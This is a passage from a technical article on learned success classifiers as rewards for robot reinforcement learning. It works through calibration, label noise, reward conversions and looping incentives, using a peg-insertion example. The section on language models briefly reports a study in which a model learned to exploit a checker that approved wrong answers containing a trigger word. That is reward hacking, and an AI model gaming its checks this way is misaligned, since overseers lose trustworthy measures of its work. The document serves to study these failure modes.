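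Other teams changed the source of the labels. *SLOPE* (2026) keeps the HIL-SERL training loop but has a person judge success while the policy runs. The policy therefore has no classifier to fool, but the person has to keep scoring throughout training. In RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to a reinforcement learning library, the operator presses one key to mark the current frame as a success and another to mark it as a failure. The script stops once it has the number of frames the user asked for. With a separate failure key, a moment of inattention is less likely to be recorded as a thumbs-down than with HIL-SERL's single button.

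*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the classifier while the policy trains. Whenever the operator confirms a success, that frame becomes a good example, and every other frame becomes a provisional bad one. The classifier's own predictions never become good examples, because training on a confident false positive would reinforce the error. The update adds randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the good frames and penalises the new classifier for moving far from the original one. After the researchers changed the lighting, the updated classifier recovered its agreement with the operator's button presses, which are not quite the same as true success, while a fixed classifier stayed poorly aligned with them.

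A team can also skip the fitting and use a ready-made model. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes how to load Robometer, one of the general reward models. Robometer takes up to eight frames by default, and a threshold can turn its estimate of success into a reward of 1 or 0. This saves the five minutes of data collection, but the team still needs scored attempts at the task to measure how often the model is wrong on that task.

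### Unequal numbers of good and bad examples

In a typical HIL-SERL data set, five out of six observations are bad, so a model that ignored the images and always answered "bad" would be 83% accurate. With the same mix, 1,200 test observations would include 200 good ones and 1,000 bad ones, and a model with 97% accuracy would get 36 of them wrong. If all 36 errors are on good observations, the model misses 18% of successes and never rewards a failure. If they are all on bad observations, it recognizes every success but rewards 3.6% of failures.

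A false-positive rate of 3.6% per observation would be a serious problem if the errors were independent, because a failed attempt of 100 steps would have a 97% chance of containing at least one false reward. HIL-SERL's results suggest that false positives were much rarer than this on the observations its policies visited, or that they came in clusters, which is plausible because neighbouring frames look alike.

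Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on good observations and on bad ones, so a model that always answers "bad" gets 50%. Zhang and colleagues use an updated classifier only if its balanced accuracy on separate test data passes a set level. This check catches a classifier that has stopped recognising success. But with the 36 errors above, balanced accuracy is 91% if all 36 are missed successes and 98.2% if all 36 are rewarded failures, even though false rewards are more dangerous for a policy in training. Reporting the two error rates separately is safer.

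Engineers often compensate for rare successes by giving each good example a larger weight w in the loss. This multiplies the odds of the best prediction:

p_w / (1 − p_w) = w · p / (1 − p)

Weighting each good example by w = 5 gives 200 good examples the same total weight as 1,000 bad ones. It also raises a prediction of 0.5 to 0.83 and one of 0.1 to 0.36. Showing each good example five times has the same effect. The weighting helps the network learn what success looks like, but its output is no longer the probability of a thumbs-up. Dividing the output's odds by w recovers that probability.

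The same thing happens without weights when the share of good observations in the training data differs from the share during use. Suppose one observation in six is good in the data, but only one in a hundred is good early in the robot's training. The odds of a good observation fall from 1:5 to 1:99, so a prediction of 0.5 should be about 0.05. This correction assumes that good observations look the same in both settings, and that bad ones do too.

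### Splitting test data by episode

Engineers measure the error rates on observations they kept out of the fit. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a random 20% of frames go into the test set, 96% of them will have at least one direct neighbour in the training data, so a network that has only memorised its training images will do well on the test.

RLinf's *Reward Model Guide* splits the data by episode, so all the data from one attempt goes either into training or into the test. With only ten recorded attempts, the test set is small. Two attempts may contain 240 frames, but they show only two ways of approaching the hole. A team can make better use of ten attempts by fitting the model ten times, leaving out a different attempt each time, and pooling the errors on the left-out attempts.

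Even this test can be too optimistic, because all ten attempts probably took place on the same afternoon. The lighting experiment in *EvoHIL* shows how a classifier can fail when only the appearance of the scene changes. Holding out a whole session recorded on another day tests for this failure.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted scores match how often the instructor approves. For example, the instructor should approve about 90% of observations with a predicted score of about 0.9. To check calibration, an engineer groups the test observations by predicted score and counts the thumbs-ups in each group. If the instructor approved 28 of 40 observations with predictions near 0.9, the approval rate is 70% and the model is overconfident.

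An overconfident model may still rank every good observation above every bad one, in which case some cut-off separates them perfectly. If the reward depends only on whether p passes a cut-off, poor calibration matters because it shifts where the reward starts. If the reward is p itself, every wrong value of p counts directly toward the return.

A common fix is to divide the logit by a constant T, the temperature, chosen on separate data. A prediction of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, and 0.7 has a logit of 0.85, so a temperature of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. This changes every prediction except 0.5 but keeps them in the same order.

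The instructor's consistency limits how high a calibrated model's predictions should be. In the button-pressing study by Yu and colleagues, people gave the same good-or-bad answer to a repeated clip 76.3% of the time. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently and equally often for every clip, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 76.3% agreement implies an e of about 0.14. A calibrated model of such a person would predict about 0.86 for a clearly good clip, and a prediction of 0.999 would be overconfident.

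### When every prediction is 0 or 1

In a small data set, the good and bad observations are often perfectly separable, meaning that some rule sorts all of them correctly. The cross-entropy then has no minimum. Suppose the network has learned a single feature x, the position of the peg in millimetres relative to a boundary. Every good observation has x = 1, every bad one has x = −1, and the prediction is σ(wx). With w = 1, the predictions are 0.73 and 0.27, and the average loss is 0.31. With w = 5, they are 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss is 0.007. A larger w always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the predictions towards 0 and 1, an effect called saturation.

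The test accuracy may be perfect at every stage, but the reward changes completely for a peg that is still outside the hole:

| Position of the peg | p with w = 1 | p with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm before the boundary | 0.047 | 0.0000000000001 |
| 2 mm before the boundary | 0.119 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 mm past the boundary | 0.731 | 0.99995 |

With w = 1, moving the peg a millimetre closer raises the reward by 0.07, and a policy can learn from that difference. With w = 10, the two failed positions get almost the same reward, so the policy has no gradient to follow until an attempt happens to succeed. HIL-SERL's reward is just as flat, which fits its 0% success rate without demonstrations and corrections.

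*SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes this failure from exploitation in an experiment with general models that estimate progress from video. In some failed training runs, the model predicted success when the robot had not succeeded. In others, it correctly predicted no success, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 mostly failed in the first way, and the paper's own model more often failed in the second. Those proportions don't apply to a classifier for one peg, but comparing predicted with true success can still help diagnose its failures. If predicted success is high and true success is low, the policy is exploiting the model. If both are low, the reward may have saturated.

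Several measures slow saturation. One is to stop training early, so HIL-SERL's 100 iterations may help. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which gives w a finite best value. Label smoothing replaces the scores 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05, so that predictions beyond those values raise the loss. A team can also leave the model unchanged and use the logarithm of p as the reward, as *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of HIL-SERL, does with its image classifiers. In the table's last column, the logarithm is about −30 at 3 mm and −20 at 2 mm, so the reward still has a slope between them.

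But a slope is useful only if it rises toward success, and thumbs-down scores don't rank the failures. For images between the good and bad examples, the predicted score depends on which images the network represents as similar. *SOLE-R1* found that models gave moderate progress scores to scenes that merely resembled the goal, for example because two objects were close together or lined up. A soft reward can similarly give a policy credit for hovering near the hole.

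The choice of bad examples therefore matters more than the amount of smoothing. *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering* (Balakuntala, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) takes its bad examples from the first 30% of each demonstration video, reasonably assuming that the task isn't finished by then. This yields many bad examples with no extra work, and the robot succeeded in all trials of peeling and writing and in 80% of cleaning trials. For the peg, however, the bad examples would only show the arm far from the hole, so nothing would train the classifier to reject a peg that stops a millimetre short. The training data in *RoboReward* (2026) suit the peg better because they include successful recordings cut off before the end, which show attempts that look right but are unfinished. *RoboReward* trains a general model, but the method works equally well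 for a small classifier, provided that somebody checks that each cut falls before success.

### Random scoring errors

So far the scores have been correct. Suppose now that the instructor sometimes presses the wrong button. Let a be the false thumbs-up rate, the share of observations deserving a thumbs-down that get a thumbs-up, and let b be the false thumbs-down rate. Let p be the prediction the model would reach with error-free scores. A recorded thumbs-up can come about in two ways. Either the observation deserved it and the instructor made no error, with probability p(1 − b), or the observation did not deserve it and the instructor slipped, with probability (1 − p)a. The fitted model learns the sum:

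learned value = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.1 + 0.7p.

| Error-free prediction p | Learned value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

The errors compress the range from 0–1 to 0.1–0.8 but don't change the order. A better observation gets a higher value as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, every observation gets the same value, and if it is above 1, the order reverses. On the scale from −1 to 1, the same errors turn a value v into −0.1 + 0.7v.

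More data makes the model's estimates of the compressed values more precise but does not remove the compression. If a and b are known, subtracting a from the model's prediction and dividing by 1 − a − b recovers p: (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9. The compression also shrinks the gap between good and bad to 0.7 of its size, so detecting the gap with the same certainty takes roughly twice as many scores (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

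With these error rates, a perfectly fitted model for the peg arm never predicts more than 0.80, so no insertion would earn a reward under Johannsmeier and Narang's cut-off of 0.85. Giving the robot the learned value itself as the reward at every step causes a different problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attempt that fails for 100 steps receives 0.1 at each step, for a return of 6.3, while an insertion after 22 steps ends the episode with a return of only 2.6. The policy would learn to keep the peg out of the hole because of errors that have nothing to do with what the robot does. Subtracting a (0.1 here) from every reward changes the returns to 0 for the failed attempt and 0.56 for the insertion.

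Kong and Yang avoid both problems by checking only whether the fitted probability is above one half. Their proof requires the probability of a "good" answer to differ from one half by at least some margin for every situation and action. A person who is right at least 80% of the time provides a margin of 0.3. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the fitted probability ends up at 0.1 for clearly bad observations and 0.8 for clearly good ones, so the verdicts are correct once there are enough scores. The number of answers their method needs does not grow as the demands on the policy become stricter. But the condition has to hold everywhere, and an instructor who is right 90% of the time on average can still be wrong most of the time about one kind of picture.

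### Errors that depend on the observation

Suppose the instructor makes few mistakes overall but usually mistakes a peg standing behind the hole for an inserted one, approving 70% of those observations. The instructor also rejects 40% of true insertions when a shadow covers the rim. The formula still applies, but each kind of observation has its own error rates. For the peg behind the hole, p = 0 and a = 0.7, so the learned value is 0.7. For the shadowed insertion, p = 1 and b = 0.4, so the learned value is 0.6. The failure therefore ranks above the success. No single pair of values for a and b can correct this ranking, and neither can any cut-off.

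This problem barely shows up in average error rates. If 20 of 1,000 bad observations show the peg behind the hole and the instructor mistakenly gives 14 of them a thumbs-up, those mistakes amount to a false thumbs-up rate of only 1.4%. But a policy that learns to put the peg there will produce observations that the instructor often misjudges on every attempt.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which all the errors are missing thumbs-ups. In their system a frame counts as good only if the operator confirms it, so the learned value is the probability of success multiplied by the probability that the operator confirms a success of that kind. If the operator confirms 80% of successes regardless of type, every value shrinks by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. If the probability of confirmation depends on the scene, the phase of the task or the operator's state, the ranking can change.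 The system itself contributes to this variation, because when the classifier detects a success before the operator has pressed the button, the system ends the episode and records the frame as a provisional bad example. The successes that the classifier recognises fastest are therefore the most likely to be mislabelled. The penalty for moving away from the original classifier presumably limits the damage.

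### Evidence from language models

There is a body of experiments on scoring errors for language models, but there seems to be no comparable one for robots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies in which a language model trains on right-or-wrong marks from a program or another model. It uses the same formula for the expected mark and writes 1 − a − b as J. In these studies, the checker can make errors on each new answer during training, whereas an instructor's errors enter the reward model once and then affect every similar observation.

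Random errors did surprisingly little harm in some of these studies. When researchers reversed the marks for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2, one model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula predicts the direction of learning better than it predicts the outcome. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. On a programming task with J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

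Errors that the model could trigger were far worse. In one experiment on arithmetic, the checker approved wrong answers containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because the model already earned more reward without it. Such a trigger may still mislead a robot early in training. If the robot almost never inserts the peg, a false reward on half its attempts is far more than it would otherwise earn.

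The results on random errors may not fully apply to a robot. The usual training method for these language models compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, which cancels the constant a, but a robot that receives a reward at every step collects that constant each time. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

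Gupta and Joshi also found that corrections based on known error rates work when all answers of the same kind have the same error rate. One such correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true rates supplied, and neither of the two main methods had been tested on errors that the model could learn to trigger. For the peg, measuring the instructor's errors separately for suspicious groups of observations would therefore be more useful than estimating one average. Checking 20 observations of a peg behind the hole with a depth gauge would reveal a 70% error rate, whereas an audit of 1,000 ordinary failures would show only 1.4%.

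## Turning the predicted score into a bounded reward

The fitted model predicts a score p for each observation, and engineers convert p into a reward for the learning algorithm. The simplest conversion uses p unchanged. Engineers also subtract a constant from p, take its logarithm or compare it with a cut-off. The robot can learn a different behaviour from each conversion, even though the predictions are the same.

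### Seven conversions

The table lists each conversion's reward range and the reward it gives for two predictions. All logarithms are natural, and the cut-off is 0.85, which Johannsmeier and Narang use for the peg.

| Reward | Range | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.6 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Credit for every step that looks good |
| 2p − 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | Approval and disapproval with equal weight |
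| p − 1 | −1 to 0 | −0.80 | −0.40 | A cost for every step before success |
| log p | No lower limit, up to 0 | −1.61 | −0.51 | A cost that still varies when p is tiny |
| −log(1 − p) | From 0, no upper limit | 0.22 | 0.92 | Credit for staying in good states |
| log p − log(1 − p), the log-odds | No limits | −1.39 | 0.41 | Credit and cost from one formula |
| 1 if p > 0.85, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | One reward for success |

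All seven keep the order of the observations, so a higher p never gives a lower reward. They differ in effect when the algorithm adds up the rewards of an episode, because then it matters whether the reward for an ordinary step is positive or negative.

The three logarithmic conversions are unbounded. As p approaches 0, log p falls without limit, and if rounding turns a very small p into exactly 0, the reward is minus infinity and training breaks down. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. If p can't go below 0.01, log p runs from −4.61 to 0, and with a minimum of 0.001 it runs from −6.91 to 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes the corresponding clip for −log(1 − p), which keeps 1 − p from falling below a small number ε, so that the reward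 runs from 0 to log(1/ε). The log-odds are the network's logit z, and keeping p between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps them between −4.60 and 4.60.

Clipping gives every observation below the floor the same reward, so the reward no longer separates better ones from worse ones. For the saturated classifier with w = 10, log p was about −30 when the peg was 3 mm short of the boundary and −20 when it was 2 mm short. A floor of 0.01 turns both into −4.61 and removes the slope that made the logarithm useful. A much lower floor keeps the slope but lets one bad step outweigh a whole episode of ordinary ones. No floor avoids both problems for a badly saturated model, so it is probably better to fix the saturation first.

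### The limit on the return

A limit on the reward also limits the return. If no reward exceeds r_max, and r_max is not negative, the return can't exceed

r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …)

Let S be the sum in brackets. Multiplying S by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, S is 100. Rewards from 0 to 1 give a return between 0 and 100, however long the episode lasts. Rewards from −1 to 1 give a return between −100 and 100, and log p, with p floored at 0.01, gives one between −461 and 0. For an episode of at most 100 steps, the sum is at most (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 63.40.

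These limits are useful because many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each situation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the maximum return is 100, a critic's estimate of 140 must be wrong, and the algorithm can lower it to 100 without collecting more data. The algorithm can't make this correction when the reward is an unclipped logarithm, because the return then has no such limit.

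A bounded return can still favour the wrong behaviour. A robot that stays at p = 0.6 forever collects a return of 60. Finishing the task ends the episode, so a robot that finishes collects a discounted reward of 1 for its last step plus whatever it earned on the way.

### Three attempts at the peg task

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and three policies behave as follows.

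- Policy A inserts the peg. It spends nine steps on the approach, each with p = 0.2. The tenth observation shows the inserted peg, p is 1, and the episode ends.
- Policy B holds the peg just above the hole, where p = 0.6, for all 100 steps.
- Policy C hits the fixture. It spends three steps at p = 0, and then a safety stop ends the episode.

With p as the reward, the return of policy A is

0.2(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁸) + 0.99⁹ = 1.73 + 0.91 = 2.64

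The other returns follow in the same way:

| Reward | A: inserts | B: hovers | C: crashes | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2.64 | 38.04 | 0 | Hovering |
| p − 1 | −6.92 | −25.36 | −2.97 | Crashing |
| 2p − 1 | −4.28 | 12.68 | −2.97 | Hovering |

None of the three ranges ranks the insertion first. With p, every step gives a positive reward, so the policy that prolongs the episode most ranks first. With p − 1, every step before success gives a negative reward, so the policy that ends the episode soonest ranks first, and a crash ends it sooner than an insertion. The symmetric range ranks the insertion last, behind the crash.

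The reward model's predictions are not the main cause of this problem, since they are highest for the inserted peg and lowest for the crash. The prediction of 0.6 for a hovering peg is too high, but a small correction would not be enough. With p as the reward, hovering at p = 0.05 for 100 steps would still earn a return of 3.17, more than the 2.64 for the insertion.

Another constant wouldn't help either. Adding c to the reward at every step of an episode with T steps changes the return by

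c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Subtracting 1 from p at every step lowers the return of the 10-step insertion by 9.56, the 100-step hover by 63.40 and the 3-step crash by 2.97. The shift would be harmless only if all three episodes had the same length, because they would then lose the same amount and keep their ranking. The insertion beats the hover only if the constant subtracted from p is more than 0.66, and it beats the crash only if the constant is less than 0.40, so no constant ranks the insertion above both.

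Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, because it multiplies every return by that number. The reward 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, therefore ranks policies the same way as p − 0.5.

### Letting the last reward continue

The ranking changes if each policy keeps receiving the reward for its last observation until step 100. Policy A then keeps receiving the reward for p = 1, because an inserted peg stays inserted, while policy C receives the reward for p = 0 after the crash.

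| Reward | A: inserts | B: hovers | C: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 56.48 | 38.04 | 0 |
| p − 1 | −6.92 | −25.36 | −63.40 |
| 2p − 1 | 49.56 | 12.68 | −63.40 |

The insertion now ranks first, the hover second and the crash third with every range. All episodes count as 100 steps long, so each shift changes all three returns by the same amount. The choice between p, p − 1 and 2p − 1 is now a matter of convenience.

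When the episode ends, the computer can calculate the remaining rewards and give them as one sum, so the arm doesn't have to stay still for 90 steps. This also works after a crash, when the motors should stop. The calculation depends on what the final observation shows, so the camera has to record one more image after the safety stop.

With this repair, most of the return now depends on the reward model's prediction for one final image. In the example, the approach contributes 1.73 of the return of 56.48, and the inserted peg contributes the rest. If the model wrongly gave p = 1 to a peg standing behind the hole, and the program ended the episode there, the robot would get the same reward as for a real insertion.

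Taking the logarithm partly solves the problem without a continuing reward, because it can penalize a bad step heavily. With a floor of 0.01, the returns are −13.92 for the insertion, −32.38 for the hover and −13.68 for the crash, so the crash ranks slightly above the insertion. With a floor of 0.001, the crash's return falls to −20.52 and the insertion ranks first. The floor therefore acts as the penalty for crashing, but an unreliable one, because a robot that crashed on its very first step would receive only −6.91 and again rank above the insertion.

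### People praise more than they criticise

The example assumes that ordinary steps get a fairly high reward, which is realistic with human trainers. In their article on discounting, Knox and Stone cite an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Over the whole session, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone also added up the signals from 46 of their own trainers, 27 who had taught an agent Tetris and 19 who had taught one to drive a car up a hill. Praise outweighed criticism for 45 of them and equaled it for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

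One possible explanation is that people use praise to tell the learner that a move was right, and don't think of it as an amount the learner will add up. If a robot steps away from the goal and then turns back, it makes sense to praise it for turning back. But a robot that adds up its rewards can step away and turn back repeatedly, collecting praise each time.

Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit, meaning a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state with a positive total reward. With a discount factor of 1, repeating a positive circuit forever gives an infinite return, which no reward for reaching the goal can exceed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is finite but not small. For example, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step has a return of about 0.5 × 100 = 50.

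Knox and Stone's first test used the 19 trainers of the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to get over one of them. They fitted a reward model to each trainer's signals, kept the models fixed and trained new agents on them for 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps. With a discount factor of 1, the agents for all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance. With 0.99, the agents for 18 of the 19 did. The agents were still learning, since for all 19 models the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent with a discount factor of 0. The researchers watched five of the agents, and each was driving in a loop.

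These trainers had originally taught an agent that looked only one step ahead, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently. The second test removed this doubt by having people train agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. After exclusions, there were 42 trainers, spread over discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006).

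At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers tried to adapt by giving more criticism than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. This was usually not enough to prevent positive circuits. The reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly criticised. The trainers whose models had none had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism.

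The problem is worse than in these experiments when thumbs-up and thumbs-down are coded as 1 and 0, because a thumbs-down can't cancel a thumbs-up. If the reward is p, every loop through observations with p above 0 is a positive circuit. If the reward is 2p − 1, a loop is a positive circuit when p averages more than 0.5 along it. An instructor who follows a strict rule, such as "thumbs-up only if the peg is fully in", would avoid most of the bias towards praise, but even a well-trained model rarely predicts exactly 0 for a peg near the hole.

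### Removing the incentive to loop

Knox and Stone consider making every reward negative and decide against it. An always-negative reward makes every ending attractive to the agent, which is right only if all endings are successes. A trainer could no longer teach the agent that one ending is good and another bad. In the peg example, the reward p − 1 has this problem because it makes the crash attractive.

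Their preferred remedy was the continuing task, in which reaching the goal returns the agent to the start. This has the same effect as giving the agent a reward at the goal equal to the return it can expect from a fresh start. When they repeated the maze experiment with this change and about 20 trainers per group, the discount factor no longer made much difference as long as it was below 1. The group with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, but its lead was not statistically significant.

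Some of the far-sighted agents could also reach the goal without following their usual route. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained agents with an obstacle on the best path, two cells before the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way. With 0.9, 1 of 14 did, and with lower discount factors none did. When the 0.99 agents were started from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of 19 reached the goal every time.

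In the maze, the algorithm could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times between moves. A robot with camera images can't do this, and its algorithm mostly updates the values of states near those it has visited. Knox and Stone imitated this limitation with a second algorithm that planned only from the current cell. In the continuing maze with a discount factor of 0.99, the median agent then took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 under the original algorithm. The agents started with a value of 0 for every cell, and because the rewards were mostly positive, the cells they had visited soon had higher values than the unexplored ones. Knox and Stone conclude that mostly positive human reward is a problem even in continuing tasks when the algorithm mostly updates nearby states.

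Once the final reward continues, p − 1 and p rank all behaviours identically. One argument for p − 1 is that it brings the value of every visited situation below the initial value of 0, so unexplored situations look better than familiar ones. This always happens when the values are stored in a table, but it only tends to happen in a neural network, where one update changes the estimates for many situations.

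### What rewards of one sign teach on their own

Imitation learning provides a cleaner test of how much the sign of the reward matters, because researchers in that field have used several of the same conversions. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the robot's. Its output D, the estimated probability that a move came from the expert, takes the place of p, and the robot earns reward for moves that look like the expert's. The arithmetic of the conversions also applies to a classifier fitted to thumbs-up scores, but the success rates don't, because no instructor scores anything in GAIL.

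Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a tiny example with the reward −log(1 − D). The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping robot goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, again to state 2, and only then to the goal. The expert never moves backwards, so a fully trained discriminator gives that move D = 0 and a reward of 0. The move from state 1 to state 2 gets D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.69, and the final move gets D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

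- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop still yields more reward than the expert's route, even though the discriminator recognises the backward move perfectly. The expert's route would yield more only if the reward for the first move were below 0.022, about one-thirtieth of its current value.

Jena and colleagues extend the argument to a robot that never finishes. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert move and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, the robot can make the last expert move and collect R once, or it can alternate between a wrong move and a correct one and collect R at every second step. With a discount factor of γ, alternating forever is worth γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more. When γ is 0.99, it is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing. They call this incentive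 to stay in the episode "survival bias", and the opposite incentive, which negative rewards create, "termination bias".

In some tasks, survival bias can be mistaken for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose episodes end when it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every move, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A good result with a reward that never changes sign may therefore come from the sign. Repeating the training with a constant in place of p is a simple way to check.

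The same reward, −log(1 − D), failed on tasks that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to touch one of three blocks or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the policy completely failed to reproduce the behaviour.

The log-odds can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that they are mostly negative at the start of training, because the discriminator can easily tell the clumsy robot from the expert. The robot then learns to end the episode early to avoid more negative rewards. A success classifier has the same problem because almost no observation shows success early in training. Its p is close to 0 nearly all the time, so both the log-odds and 2p − 1 penalize almost every step. If the arm can trigger a safety stop, it may learn to do that first.

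### A learned reward for the end of the episode

The paper's method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, drops the assumption that the reward after an episode ends is 0. When an episode ends, the program adds an artificial final state in which an extra input is 1 and all other inputs are 0. The discriminator trains on these final states along with the rest of the data. If the expert's episodes end at the goal and the robot's run until the time limit, the discriminator treats the final state as typical of the expert and gives it a high reward, which encourages the robot to finish. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

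In this scheme, the final state's reward r continues forever, so it is worth γr/(1 − γ), or 99r with a discount factor of 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues tried adding this sum directly to the last reward, but training was much less stable than when the algorithm learned the final state's value step by step. The one-time reward in the peg example may have the same drawback, especially if p for the final observation is uncertain. An error of 0.1 in p changes the one-time reward by almost 10 if it stands for a reward that continues forever.

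Jena and colleagues tested the method on five small grid worlds. In two of them, an episode can end only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure, when the robot opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order or touches lava. They trained each agent three times and tested it on 20 episodes each time.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | Constant log 0.5 | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | Log-odds |
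|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 0% | 100% | 25% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 38% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 0% | 83% | 0% | 70% | 91% |
| Pass the lava | 0% | 85% | 65% | 76% | 97% |

The always-positive reward failed on every task. The constant negative reward, which contains no information about the task, was enough to get the robot across an empty room, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the negative reward. On the task with four doors, Discriminator-Actor-Critic did about as well as opening a door at random. Its final state has the same inputs whichever door the robot opened, so the method can learn that ending is good but not which ending is better.

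That weakness should not affect a success classifier that scores the real final image, because pictures of an inserted peg and a peg jammed against the fixture are different inputs, and the model can give them different rewards. Anyone who copies the method for a robot should therefore keep the last observation and let its score continue, instead of replacing it with a blank marker.

The log-odds did best on all three tasks with bad endings. Their lead over log D is small for three training runs, and the researchers compared against their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which, unlike the original, learned only from fresh experience. Their theoretical argument also assumes that a wrong move lowers the total reward by as much as a right move raises it. An equal loss then cancels each gain in a loop, so the loop's total can't be positive. The hovering peg breaks this assumption because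 it stays at p = 0.6 and never has to make a wrong move. With p kept between 0.01 and 0.99 and no continuing reward, the log-odds give the hover 25.71, the insertion −7.79 and the crash −13.65. A reward that can be positive or negative protects against loops only if the model scores some part of the loop below one half.

### Paying only above a threshold

A threshold removes the reward for hovering the peg. If the robot earns 1 when p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, and success ends the episode, the returns are 0.99⁹ = 0.91 for the insertion and 0 for both the hover and the crash. The insertion ranks first without any continuing reward, and the return can never exceed 1 because the robot can collect the reward only once.

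The choice of cut-off and a per-step penalty can each undo the benefit. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hovering peg counts as a success on its first step and earns 1, more than the real insertion. If an engineer adds a penalty of 1 for every step before success, to make the robot faster, the insertion is worth −7.73 and the crash −2.97, so crashing again scores higher than inserting the peg. The discount factor already favours faster insertions, and a step penalty is safe only if crashing carries a larger total penalty than failing for a full episode.

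The threshold also gives the hover and the crash the same reward, so it provides no guidance to a policy that has never succeeded. In HIL-SERL, human demonstrations and corrections provided that guidance. Choosing the cut-off is also difficult, and a small set of measurements from a general model is useful here.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. To save time on the real robot, they generated 500 imagined attempts at each task with a video model and used a reward model to pick out the successful ones. They then trained the policy to imitate these and the successful real attempts. The reward model was Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, fine-tuned on success and failure labels from their own robot. It took 16 frames of an attempt as input and classified the attempt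 as a success or a failure.

When the team took the model's yes or no at face value, it approved too many failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the model's probability for "yes" was above 0.8. For a comparison, they labelled 40 attempts by hand, 22 successes and 18 failures:

| | Direct yes or no | Probability of "yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes missed | 7 | 12 |
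| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |
| Share of accepted attempts that were successes | 65% | 83% |
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 62.5% | 65% |

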